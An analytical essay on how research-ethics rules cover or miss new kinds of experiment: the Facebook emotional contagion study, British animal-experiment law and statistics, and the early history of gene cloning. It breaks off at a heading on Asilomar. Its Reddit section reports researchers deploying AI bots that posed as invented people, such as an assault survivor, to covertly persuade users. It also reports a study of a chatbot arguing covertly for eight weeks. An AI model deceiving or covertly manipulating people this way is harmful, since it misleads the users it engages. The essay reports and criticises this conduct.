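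Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that review boards like the one at Stanford, their own university, interpret the words "about whom" as excluding studies of algorithms rather than human behaviour. Most AI research therefore never reaches a board.

Suppose a social media company wants to test whether a new way of ranking posts makes users gloomier. Whether anyone has to review the experiment depends on four questions.

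1. Is it research? The company can say that it is improving a product and has no interest in generalizable knowledge, although this is hard to maintain if it publishes the results.
2. Does a federal agency conduct, support or regulate the work? If not, the Common Rule does not bind the company, whatever the experiment does to people.
3. Does a university researcher take part? If the company runs the experiment and hands over only results without names, the university may decide that its researcher never dealt with human subjects.
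4. If the rule does apply, is consent still necessary? According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a board may waive it if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would be impracticable otherwise.

A study of public posts escapes these rules more easily. The researcher contacts nobody, and a post that anyone can read is not private information, so the study may have no human subjects. If a board disagreed, an exemption for publicly available information would usually apply. The people who wrote the posts may still object. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how the psychologist Minna Lyons and her co-authors retracted a paper after complaints from the community it concerned, even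 though they had stated that they had ethical approval.

### The Facebook experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main list of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Adam Kramer of Facebook ran the experiment and analysed the data. Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then at Cornell University, helped design it and write it up. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published their paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, in June 2014.

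The researchers wanted to know whether moods spread between people who have no face-to-face contact. Their software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained a positive or negative word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user viewed the feed, there was a 10 to 90 percent chance that a given post of the targeted kind was left out, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

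People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own updates, by 0.1 percentage points, and more negative words, by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. No effect exceeded 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the size psychologists usually call small. Participants wrote about 200 words each during the week, so the 0.1-point drop in positive words comes to roughly one word for every five people. An average this small does not rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable users, and the paper mentions no screening for age or depression.

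According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This fell well short of what the government had meant by informed consent since 1971. A policy that people accept when they join a website can't describe the procedures and risks of an experiment nobody has designed yet, and users couldn't withdraw from a study they didn't know about.

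Facebook changed people's feeds for research purposes, which fits the Common Rule's definition of an intervention quite well. The rule did not cover the experiment because Facebook was a private company using its own money. Cornell's review board then decided that the project fell outside the university's programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all three authors designed the research. It works only if conducting the experiment means running the software and collecting the data, and does not include designing the study.

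PNAS could have objected, because its policy required authors to follow the Common Rule. Its editors knew of Cornell's decision and published the paper anyway. After the public outcry, editor-in-chief Inder Verma wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* in July 2014 that Facebook had not been obliged to follow the rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the company's data. He nevertheless called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

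### The defence of routine testing

Websites constantly test changes on some of their users, a practice known as A/B testing. The Facebook paper presented its experiment as one of the company's continual tests of its ranking system. Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, disclosed in a blog post that July that the site had told some badly matched pairs of users that they were good matches. He said that experimenting on users was simply how websites worked.

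The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has made a more careful case for corporate experiments. A company may impose an untested change on all its users and hear few complaints, yet people object when it tries the change on half of them to see whether it does harm. She argues that if imposing the change on everyone would have been acceptable, testing it should be too, and that the test may well protect people.

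She is right about a lot of product testing. If a company would be willing to give either of two ranking systems to everybody, comparing them adds little risk. But the argument depends on that willingness, and nothing in the Facebook paper suggests that the company planned to adopt a feed with fewer cheerful posts. The researchers hid those posts to see whether users would become more negative. OkCupid's false match scores were not a candidate product either. When experimenters choose a condition because it may make people feel worse, they can't excuse it as something users would have faced anyway. The comparison could equally be a reason to scrutinise untested changes more closely.

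An ethics board might well have approved the Facebook study, judging the risk minimal and waiving consent, perhaps on condition that the company told users afterwards. Sedenberg and Hoffmann report that many researchers and companies have given up on informed consent online as unworkable and rely instead on privacy policies that few people can understand. They argue that consent has changed form repeatedly since the nineteenth century, so it should not be abandoned just because its current form is awkward for websites.

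### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers studied AI persuasion on Reddit without users' consent, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers did not run Reddit, so they could not call the experiment a product test. They chose r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that their bots made more than a thousand comments. The bots posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

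Unlike the Facebook experiment, this one had undergone ethics review. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that a faculty committee had reviewed it in 2024 as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", and the researchers went ahead without following the advice. An American board reviewing work under the Common Rule could have required the changes or refused approval.

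The forum's moderators also said the researchers had changed their strategy midway without consulting the committee, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media-monitoring group. Under the Common Rule, researchers must normally get a board's approval before making such a change.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was so important that they had to run such a study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also argued that none of the comments had advocated harmful positions, according to a magazine report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst took a stricter view, telling Horizons that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks even when those are low.

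The importance of studying hidden persuasion was a poor excuse on its own, since researchers can study it in other ways. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade. A debating forum is a more natural setting, and people may react differently there, but Kalla didn't have to plant invented people in a community whose rules forbade it.

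The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers wrote to them after it ended. When they complained to the university, it replied that the project had yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal. The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university was still standing by its approval at that point, although the lead researcher had received a warning.

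Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the researchers, who then decided not to publish their results. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the ethics committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities in future. The norm's most effective defenders were moderators, journalists and a company with its own reasons to keep bots off its site. They could act only because the researchers had disclosed the experiment, so a team that kept quiet might never have faced these consequences.

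### Attempts to extend the rules

Computer scientists had begun adapting the Belmont principles before the Facebook study became public. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on computer networks and security. It kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also encouraged researchers to consider people they might harm through a computer system without dealing with them directly. This suited online research better than a definition of human subjects written for clinics and laboratories. But the report was guidance, so a company that ignored it faced no penalty.

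The government had meanwhile started to revise the Common Rule. It asked for comments in July 2011, proposed changes in September 2015 and published the final version, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register in January 2017. Most researchers had to comply from January 2019. The departments revising the rule recognised that the volume of data and the ease of sharing it had not been "even imaginable" when they first adopted the rule, but they dropped two proposals that would have widened its coverage. One would have extended it to some clinical trials without federal funding, and the other would have required consent for research on biological samples with no names attached. Even the extension to clinical trials would not have covered most website experiments.

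The final rule required clearer information for prospective subjects and let them give "broad consent" to future studies of their data. It also exempted "benign behavioral interventions", brief and harmless procedures such as having adults play an online game. The exemption applies only if people agree beforehand, and researchers may deceive them only if they have agreed to that too, so neither the Facebook nor the Zurich experiment would have qualified. Regulators must also reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, because new techniques can identify people in data that once seemed anonymous.

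Some of this loosening was probably justified. Re-analysing old data can't injure anyone the way an untested drug can, and the departments argued that the risks of such work were "largely informational, not physical", though they added that the harm could still be significant. No similar argument supports leaving companies out of the rules, because paying for a risky experiment with advertising revenue doesn't make it safer.

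Under the revised rule, review boards are also not supposed to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can protect the volunteers who test a face-recognition system, for example, but should not weigh what a police state might do with it. Bernstein and colleagues set up Stanford's Ethics and Society Review to deal with such harms. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first chose proposals on merit, and a panel from fields including computer science, medicine and philosophy then reviewed them. Researchers got no money until they had completed the process.

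In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on all large grants and on 29 percent of the smaller seed grants. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to include diverse stakeholders, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

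These results are encouraging, but Bernstein and colleagues were evaluating a process they had designed, and the researchers who praised it might want money from the same programme again. The survey also didn't show whether the finished projects did less harm, so the trial is better evidence that a funder can get researchers to think about ethics early than that doing so reduces harm. The same method can't work for a company that pays for its own research, unless the company chooses to set up its own review. Microsoft's research division did so in 2013, which Bernstein and colleagues describe as unusual.

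### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

HHS ended its Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections on 31 March 2025. The committee's outside experts had advised the government since 2003, and their recent work had covered research on children and the use of AI (Bourque and Hesse, 2025, *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*). The decision may have had little to do with research ethics, since the department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees that year, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0*.

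The committee could not punish anyone, and the rules and review boards remained in place without it. However, it had helped work out how old rules should apply to new techniques, and the rules for online research badly need that kind of work. It advised the Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees review boards. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has criticised the cuts, says the office rarely takes enforcement action.

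On 29 January 2026, NIH announced that it would stop classing basic experimental studies in humans as clinical trials, as it had done since broadening its definition in 2014. In these studies, researchers assign people to different conditions to learn how the body or mind works, with no immediate aim of improving health. For applications due on or after 25 May 2026, researchers no longer have to register such studies or report their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. The change also applies to education research and to social and behavioural science, according to AERA's *NIH Basic Experimental Studies Involving Humans No Longer Classified as Clinical Trials* (2026).

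This decision did not weaken the consent requirement. NIH's *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans (BESH)* (2026) states that protections for human subjects and the agency's data-sharing policy continue to apply. But through registration, outsiders can learn that an experiment exists even if the researchers never publish it, so the public lost one way to find out about unpublished experiments. NIH said that policies on sharing results had changed since 2014 and that it wanted to reduce paperwork. It did not cite evidence that the studies had proved safer than expected.

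The Food and Drug Administration proposed in September 2022 to bring its human-subjects rules closer to the Common Rule, but it had not finished by April 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview. The overview also raises the question of whether the Common Rule adequately protects people when researchers use their identifiable private information to develop AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that in June 2026 the HHS inspector general asked for views on easing the anti-kickback rules that affect payments to people in clinical trials.

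### Wording, observance and reach

The Common Rule stayed virtually unchanged from 1991 to 2017, and the revised version still makes informed consent the default. Facebook's researchers also claimed to have informed consent, but they meant that users had accepted the website's data policy. The continued use of the term is therefore little evidence of what people actually agreed to.

Whether researchers follow the rules is harder to judge, because most of the evidence concerns what they report and not what they do. A 2021 study found that only 13.9 percent of papers using Reddit data mentioned a review board or used a similar term, although many of those papers may not have needed review. In AI research, reporting differed widely between the two conferences in McKee's survey. At NeurIPS, 53.6 percent of papers with original human data reported ethical review and 43.8 percent reported consent.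 At AAAI, the figures were 9.9 and 2.6 percent. In 2021, NeurIPS began using a checklist that asked authors about risks to participants and review-board approval, which may explain part of the difference. If so, conferences can influence at least what researchers report, even when no federal agency is involved.

Human-subjects rules have weakened most in how much experimentation they cover, as more of it moved to companies that the Common Rule did not bind. Nobody can quantify the loss, because companies don't publish how many experiments they run, and many would dispute that a product test is research at all.

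AI companies pay large numbers of people to label data and judge model output, and McKee describes a continuing debate over whether these workers are research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body for language-technology researchers, lists them separately from human subjects in its checklist for authors. Some companies ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before taking part in studies of new models. McKee worries that these agreements may deter participants from reporting harm, even when the terms allow it.

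## Animal experimentation rules from the 1876 Act to 2026

The Common Rule mostly covers federally funded research, so a company that pays for its own experiments can often work outside it. Britain's 1876 law on animal experiments, by contrast, applied to anyone who experimented on a living vertebrate, whoever was paying, and government inspectors have visited laboratories ever since. The British case is therefore good evidence of what happens to a rule when inspections continue and the experiments change, but it can't show what scientists do once control ends.

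### The anaesthesia compromise

Some scientists worried about hurting animals long before any law required them to. In 1664 the English experimenter Robert Hooke opened a living dog's chest to study breathing, and wrote that he was unlikely to do it again "because of the torture of the creature". He wished for a drug that would make the animal insensible, but doubted that any opiate could. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* (Holmes and Friese, 2020) recounts that he did a similar experiment three years later anyway. Doctors began using ether and chloroform in the 1840s, which gave later physiologists a way to make animals insensible.

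According to Hubrecht and Carter (2019), in *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique*, the British Association for the Advancement of Science adopted principles in 1871, five years before the 1876 Act, that called for anaesthesia, skilled experimenters and no needless repetition. A Royal Commission investigated animal experiments in 1875, and in Holmes and Friese's account its hearings showed that scientists could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Anaesthesia offered scientists and their critics a compromise, since experiments could continue without the pain that critics objected to. The compromise offered nothing to people who wanted to abolish the experiments, and it gave no weight to an animal's possible interest in staying alive.

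The *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876* (Irish Statute Book) banned any experiment "calculated to give pain", which then meant likely to cause pain, unless the experimenter met several conditions. He needed a licence from the Home Secretary, and he had to be seeking new knowledge of physiology or knowledge that would help save life or relieve suffering. The animal had to be under an anaesthetic strong enough to prevent pain "during the whole of the experiment". If it was likely to be in pain afterwards, or had suffered a serious injury, the experimenter had to kill it before it woke. Curare, a poison that paralyses animals, did not count as an anaesthetic. A first offence carried a fine of up to £50, and a later one up to £100 or three months in prison.

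Certificates allowed exceptions. With the right one, a scientist could let an animal wake after an operation, demonstrate an experiment in a lecture, or do without anaesthetics if they would "necessarily" defeat the purpose of the experiment. Using a dog or cat without anaesthetics required a further statement that no other kind of animal would do. The president of a learned society or medical body had to sign each certificate, usually along with a professor of a medical science. The Home Secretary, who also licensed the scientists, could cancel a certificate, and no one could prosecute a licensed scientist without his written consent.

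### Bacteriology and the exception

The commission of 1875 heard almost entirely about physiology, in which experimenters cut animals open to see how their organs worked. Bacteriology hardly existed at the time. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (Paget, 1904) reported that six in seven experiments were by then bacteriological. Stephen Paget, who supported animal research, called the lawyers who drafted the Act "very bad prophets", though he allowed that they may have been good lawyers.

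If a scientist injected a guinea pig with material that might contain tuberculosis, officials treated the injection as an experiment likely to cause pain, because the disease might hurt even though the needle prick was trivial. The experiment lasted until the animal recovered or died, which could take weeks, and the Act required anaesthesia the whole time. A licence alone therefore did not permit the experiment, and the certificate for animals that woke after surgery applied only if the scientist had used an anaesthetic to begin with. The scientist needed Certificate A, which allowed experiments without anaesthetics, even to give a mouse an injection that did it no harm.

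Three annual returns to the Home Office show how quickly the exception became the usual practice. Paget reprinted the return for 1902. *The Hospital*, a medical weekly, reported the 1908 return in *Experiments on Living Animals* (1909), and *Vivisection* (1920) gives the figures for 1919.

| Year | Experiments with anaesthetics | Experiments without | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 2,130 | 12,776 | 86% |
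| 1908 | 2,851 | 85,783 | 97% |
| 1919 | 4,459 | 58,228 | 93% |

In 1919 scientists carried out 62,687 experiments, about 93 percent of them (58,228) without the Act's central protection. The number of surgical experiments had doubled since 1902, but injections had grown much faster.

Defenders of the system could fairly answer that most experiments were minor procedures. *Vivisection* reports that public health authorities did more than 24,000 of the 1919 experiments, and that over 25,000 were done to test drugs, vaccines and antitoxic sera. Most involved an injection, a change of food or the taking of a little blood, and many injections had no effect on the animal. Anaesthetising a mouse for an injection would spare it almost no pain, and keeping it unconscious for the weeks a disease might take to develop would probably kill it and ruin the experiment. The inspector's report for 1902 stated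 that no certificate had allowed any cutting without anaesthetics beyond the opening of a surface vein.

This defence is convincing for the injection itself but less so for the disease that followed. Scientists were giving animals tuberculosis and diphtheria toxin, and for these experiments the Home Office relied on a condition in the licence. If an animal was in pain, the scientist had to kill it under anaesthetic as soon as he had his main result, but it could suffer until then. For most experiments, a rule meant to prevent pain had come to limit only how long it could last. The inspector wrote that most animals seemed well and ate normally until shortly before death, but appetite is a rough guide to how an animal feels.

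The law nevertheless covered bacteriology better than the Common Rule covered websites. Its drafters had defined its scope by the likelihood of pain rather than by surgery, so it applied to experiments nobody had foreseen. Each experiment still required a licence, a certificate and a report from the scientist. The anaesthesia requirement stopped applying to most experiments, though licensing still covered nearly all of them. The reduced use of anaesthesia was partly justified, because it would have done little for most of the injected animals.

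Officials also changed the rules without returning to Parliament. The certificate for animals that woke after surgery originally required anaesthesia throughout the experiment, but the Home Office changed this to the whole of the "initial operation". Opponents said scientists could now wound an animal under anaesthetic and torment it once it woke. Paget replied that the change only brought this certificate into line with the one for injections. The licence did require anaesthetics for any further operation.

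It is harder to say how well scientists obeyed the rules. The inspector's report for 1902 lists only four irregularities. Three licensees had kept working after a certificate expired, and one had given guinea pigs and rabbits an anaesthetic while holding the certificate for experiments without one. But *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics* (Clutton, 2020) dates a mismanaged anaesthetic given to a dog at University College London to the same year, and the inspector's report lists nothing like it. The incident later set off street disorder between medical students and a coalition of antivivisectionists, trade unionists and suffragettes. Supervision was also thin. About 2,100 people held licences in the 1940s, and the Home Office still had only six inspectors at the end of that decade.

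### The 3Rs, from a neglected book to a statute

By the 1960s British scientists were doing millions of animal experiments a year. The 1876 Act, which focused on licences and anaesthetics, gave them little reason to ask whether they needed so many. In 1954 the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a group that worked with scientists and kept out of the vivisection debate, hired the zoologist William Russell to study humane methods. *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which he published with the microbiologist Rex Burch in 1959, set out three aims, now called the 3Rs. Replacement means using something that can't feel, such as a tissue culture, in place of a conscious animal. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Refinement means making procedures less severe for the animals that scientists still use. Scientists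 should consider them in that order, since there is nothing to refine if an experiment can be done without animals.

For about twenty years the book had little effect. Kirk (2017), in *Recovering The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, attributes much of this to Russell's writing. Russell moved from biochemistry to psychoanalysis to classical history, and argued that denying consciousness in animals was a sign of childhood trauma. Charles Hume, who had founded the federation and commissioned the work, called the style "high-falutin', complicated, obscure, and too long winded". The book was also so careful not to accuse anyone that scientists could take it as approval of what they already did. One reviewer expected it to go unread until somebody needed to answer an antivivisectionist.

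Hubrecht and Carter report that Burch had a simpler explanation. The ideas were new, and a government committee under Sir Sydney Littlewood had been pessimistic about replacing animals. This is probably closer to the truth. As Kirk himself points out, most people who follow the 3Rs today have never read the book, so its prose can't have been the main obstacle. Scientists in 1959 had few substitutes for animals, and nobody required them to look for any.

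Both things then changed, largely under pressure from people whom scientists regarded as enemies. Antivivisection societies had campaigned for a century without slowing the growth of animal research, and they disagreed about whether to demand abolition at once or by stages. Replacement was a practical goal that both camps could support. In 1961 three of the societies set up a trust to pay for research into alternatives, but scientists distrusted its origins. The Fund for the Replacement of Animals in Medical Experiments (FRAME), founded in 1969, did better because it argued in scientific terms and avoided confrontation. *Advocates for animal welfare* (Colborne, 2024) describes how FRAME joined a "Triple Alliance" that sent the Home Office proposals for a new law in 1983 and influenced the government's White Paper. In 1984 the government gave FRAME its first grant for research into replacements.

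The 3Rs became law once campaigners, researchers and officials each had reasons to support them. One reason scientists wanted a new law was that they felt the 1876 Act did too little to protect them from accusations of cruelty, according to *What price research*, a complaint about over-regulation by the physiologists Coote and Hudlicka. By the 1980s, regulators and drug companies were also looking for alternatives to animal toxicity tests, and Switzerland and West Germany had begun to require scientists to consider such alternatives.

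Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, the Home Secretary must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit before licensing a project, and must be satisfied that the applicant has given "adequate consideration" to achieving the same purpose without protected animals. Sparks and Brooman (2017), in *Brexit A New Dawn for Animals Used in Research*, say that this in effect put the 3Rs into British law. The "adequate consideration" clause alone covers only replacement, but using fewer animals (reduction) and gentler methods (refinement) also helps an applicant when officials weigh harm against benefit. European law required much the same from November 1986 and named the 3Rs in 2010.

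The new Act also covered more than the old one, applying to anything done for science that might cause an animal "pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm". O'Donoghue's *U.K. Toughens Animal Regulations* noted that this included antiserum production and many small interferences in field studies for the first time. Because the Act did not tie protection to a single technique, as the anaesthesia rule had, a new kind of experiment was less likely to make its main safeguard irrelevant.

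Control is much tighter than when there were six inspectors. Smith, Bussell and colleagues (2026), in *Animal research in the UK*, explain that a project now needs licences for the institution, the project and each person who handles the animals. A local ethics body reviews the plan before a Home Office inspector does, and approval often takes up to a year. Smith and colleagues, one of whom works for the Home Office, write that the robustness of this process "cannot be questioned". Coote and Hudlicka think the controls go too far. In their example, based on real cases, a researcher breaks the law by giving an animal an injection without the toxin as a comparison, even though this harms the animal less. Breaking licence conditions can bring up to two years in prison, so good compliance in British laboratories is weak evidence of what their staff would do unwatched.

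### Genetically altered mice

Scientists learned to alter the genes of mice at about the time Parliament was replacing the 1876 Act. That Act dealt with painful experiments, so it was poorly suited to a mouse bred with a genetic defect, which can be ill all its life without anyone cutting or injecting it. The 1986 Act lists breeding for scientific use among the purposes a project licence can cover, so altered mice came under the law and were included in the official count.

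Breeding genetically altered mice takes many animals. If a study needs 20 mice with two copies of an altered gene, and each parent carries one copy, only about a quarter of the offspring will be suitable. The scientist has to breed about 80, and many of the other 60 may still count as breeding procedures although nobody experiments on them.

The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) shows that the number of procedures fell from 1987 to 2001, rose to a peak in 2015 and then fell again. Genetically altered mice probably explain much of the rise, though a change in European rules in 2014 also affected the figures near the peak. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 2,537,507, the lowest under the 1986 Act. Of these procedures, 1,219,976, or 48 percent, were for creating and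 breeding altered animals, mostly mice. About 550,000 more were experiments on altered animals, so about 70 percent of all procedures involved altered animals.

A rising total did not necessarily mean more suffering. In Hobson's figures, 72 percent of the breeding procedures fell below the legal threshold for harm, which is the pain of a skilfully inserted needle. In *The 3Rs* (2000), Jon Richmond, then the Home Office's chief inspector of animal research, regretted that people judged progress only by the number of animals used. Using fewer can make things worse, such as when a scientist puts each animal through more, or uses so few that someone has to repeat the study.

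The statistics also grade the pain and distress of a procedure without reporting killing separately, so a healthy surplus mouse that a laboratory kills painlessly can appear in them as almost unharmed. Holmes and Friese trace this attitude to killing to the compromise of the 1870s, which protected animals from pain but did not treat death as a problem. Laboratories now breed over a million animals a year that they never experiment on, which few people in 1876 could have expected. This is a large gap in the law if a mouse has an interest in living, but a fairly small one if only its suffering matters.

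### Rats and mice in American law

Congress passed the law now called the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, after reports that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The law was mainly about dogs and cats. As laboratories came to rely on rodents, the Department of Agriculture left rats, mice and birds out of its regulations, and in 2002 Congress amended the Act itself to exclude those bred for research. The Act also excludes fish, reptiles and amphibians because it covers only warm-blooded animals.

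British figures show roughly how much this leaves out. Mice, rats and birds made up 80 percent of British procedures in 2025, and fish, amphibians and reptiles nearly 16 percent. If Britain adopted the American definition, and its laboratory mice, rats and birds were all bred for research, the law would cover only about 4 percent of the procedures it covers now. The American exclusion removed far more animals from protection than bacteriology did in Britain, where injected mice stayed within the licensing system.

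Funding rules fill part of the gap. Public Health Service policy covers all living vertebrates in the work it funds, so a university that studies mice with NIH money needs approval from its animal care committee. Hubrecht and Carter report that both this policy and the Department of Agriculture's regulations require institutions to consider alternatives when research would cause more than slight or momentary pain. But a company that uses its own money to study mice bred for research may be bound by neither, much as Facebook was not bound by the Common Rule. Some companies voluntarily seek private accreditation. No federal agency counts all the rats and mice in American laboratories, so no one can calculate what share the funding rules protect.

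### The plans to replace animal tests

The British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science in November 2025. For some tests, it set dates after which only validated alternatives should satisfy British requirements. The date was the end of 2025 for the pyrogen test, in which technicians inject a medicine into rabbits to see whether it causes a fever, and the end of 2026 for tests of skin irritation, eye irritation and skin sensitisation. The strategy also aims to end licences for using the forced swim test as a model of depression. In that test, a scientist puts a mouse in water too deep to stand in, with no way out.

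The Home Office figures suggest that these targets were chosen because laboratories had nearly met them already. In 2025 British laboratories did no pyrogen tests of the targeted kind, and no skin or eye irritation tests to meet British requirements. They did 31 skin sensitisation procedures, all on mice. They reported 93 forced swim procedures, but 53 were water-maze memory tests. The strategy was published in November, so it can't have caused such low numbers for the whole year, but it may still prevent the tests from coming back.

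The strategy will be harder to carry out for dogs and monkeys. The 1986 Act allows scientists to use them only if no other species is suitable or obtainable, yet procedures on dogs rose by 9 percent in 2025, to 2,889, and those on primates by 15 percent, to 2,236. Most were for regulatory purposes, chiefly to check the safety of medicines and medical devices. Drug regulators usually expect safety data from a second species that is not a rodent, which creates demand for dogs despite the Act's restrictions. The Home Office plans to start publishing figures for several of the tests involved.

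A US law of December 2022 removed the statutory requirement to test new drugs on animals before trying them on people. It permitted alternatives but did not require companies to use them. The Conservative politician George Eustice took such changes as a sign that Britain, long ahead on animal welfare, had arguably fallen behind. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of medicines, and for other drugs. It hoped to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. Its reasons included sparing animals and lowering development costs and drug prices. In the same month, NIH said that it would set up an office to promote research without animals.

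### Conscience or a cheaper test

A company will replace an animal test with a cell culture that gives a better answer for less money, whether or not it cares about animal welfare. Hubrecht and Carter say that replacement methods can be much cheaper and quicker than animal studies. Smith and colleagues describe the same incentive in quality control for vaccines and other biological medicines, which uses up to 10 million animals a year worldwide. These tests are expensive, and their results vary so much that they can delay the release of important medicines. A 2025 World Health Organization guideline urges manufacturers and regulators to stop using animal tests for this purpose where the science allows. Richmond, whose job was to enforce the 3Rs, thought that the wish to do better science had driven progress at least as much as the wish to spare animals.

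Opponents of animal experiments, including antivivisection societies, paid for much of the early work on the cheaper tests, when most scientists doubted that research into alternatives would lead anywhere. Britain's national centre for the 3Rs, which the government set up in 2004, now spends £7 million to £8 million a year on research and innovation. Richmond explained that a more accurate test can look like a failure, because regulators judge it by whether it reproduces the results of the old animal test, which may be unreliable. Moral pressure helps to get a substitute invented and approved, and after that its lower price can be the main reason people adopt it.

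There is some evidence that scientists have absorbed the norm. *Cultures of care* (Friese, Nuyts and Pardo-Guerra, 2019) surveyed 230 people doing animal research in the United Kingdom and found that being British was associated with seeing animal care as crucial to good science. All of them worked under the same law, so the law alone can't explain the difference between British and other respondents. But the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour, and a scientist who thinks stressed mice give bad data has a practical reason to look after the animals even without having absorbed the norm.

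Monoclonal antibody production gives a better idea of what happens outside a regulator's jurisdiction. Laboratories once made the antibodies by growing tumours in the bellies of live mice, which causes considerable distress, and cell culture later became a workable replacement. By 2000 Britain required exceptional justification for using mice, but Richmond found many organisations abroad that would do so on contract without first trying cell culture. He warned that regulation might only move the less humane work to other countries. Foreign suppliers also had access to cell culture, so the existence of a substitute was not enough to end the practice, at least in 2000. British laboratories reported no use of the mouse method in 2025.

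The latest fall in British numbers raises the same problem. Manufacturers use batch potency tests to check that each batch of a product has the right strength. Hobson reports that the number of mice in these tests dropped from 52,213 in 2024 to 412 in 2025, which equals about half of the net fall in all British procedures that year. Hobson quotes Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, a group that supports the use of animals in science, who says numbers can fall because of new technology or because work moves overseas. His group doesn't yet know which explains the drop.

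## Recombinant DNA guidelines from Asilomar to their planned replacement in 2026

Unlike Britain's rules on animal experiments, which Parliament imposed and inspectors enforced, the rules for recombinant DNA started with the scientists who had invented the technique. They asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments before anyone had been harmed, and for two years they relied on little more than peer pressure. NIH then made the rules a condition of its grants, and relaxed them as fears faded and companies began using the technique with their own money.

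### Cutting and joining DNA

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. To clone a gene, a scientist opens the ring with an enzyme such as EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends. The same enzyme leaves matching ends on DNA from any other organism, so the pieces join when the scientist mixes them, and a second enzyme seals the gaps. Some bacteria then take up the new ring, and each grows into a colony that copies the foreign gene and may also make the protein it encodes.

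Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was among the first to plan such an experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how she told a summer course in 1971 that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, urged Berg to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. By June 1972 Mertz had made DNA rings that joined SV40 to a plasmid. She might have become the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed the rings in a steriliser.

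No rule forbade the experiment and Pollack had no authority over Mertz, so her restraint is evidence that a scientist will give up something valuable without being forced to. But her supervisor had also turned against the experiment, and she had wider political doubts about genetic engineering. Her decision also did not slow the field. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes with bacterial plasmids, and they, not Mertz, became the legal inventors of the technique. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone frog DNA, which he chose partly because it seemed less likely to raise safety concerns.

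### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

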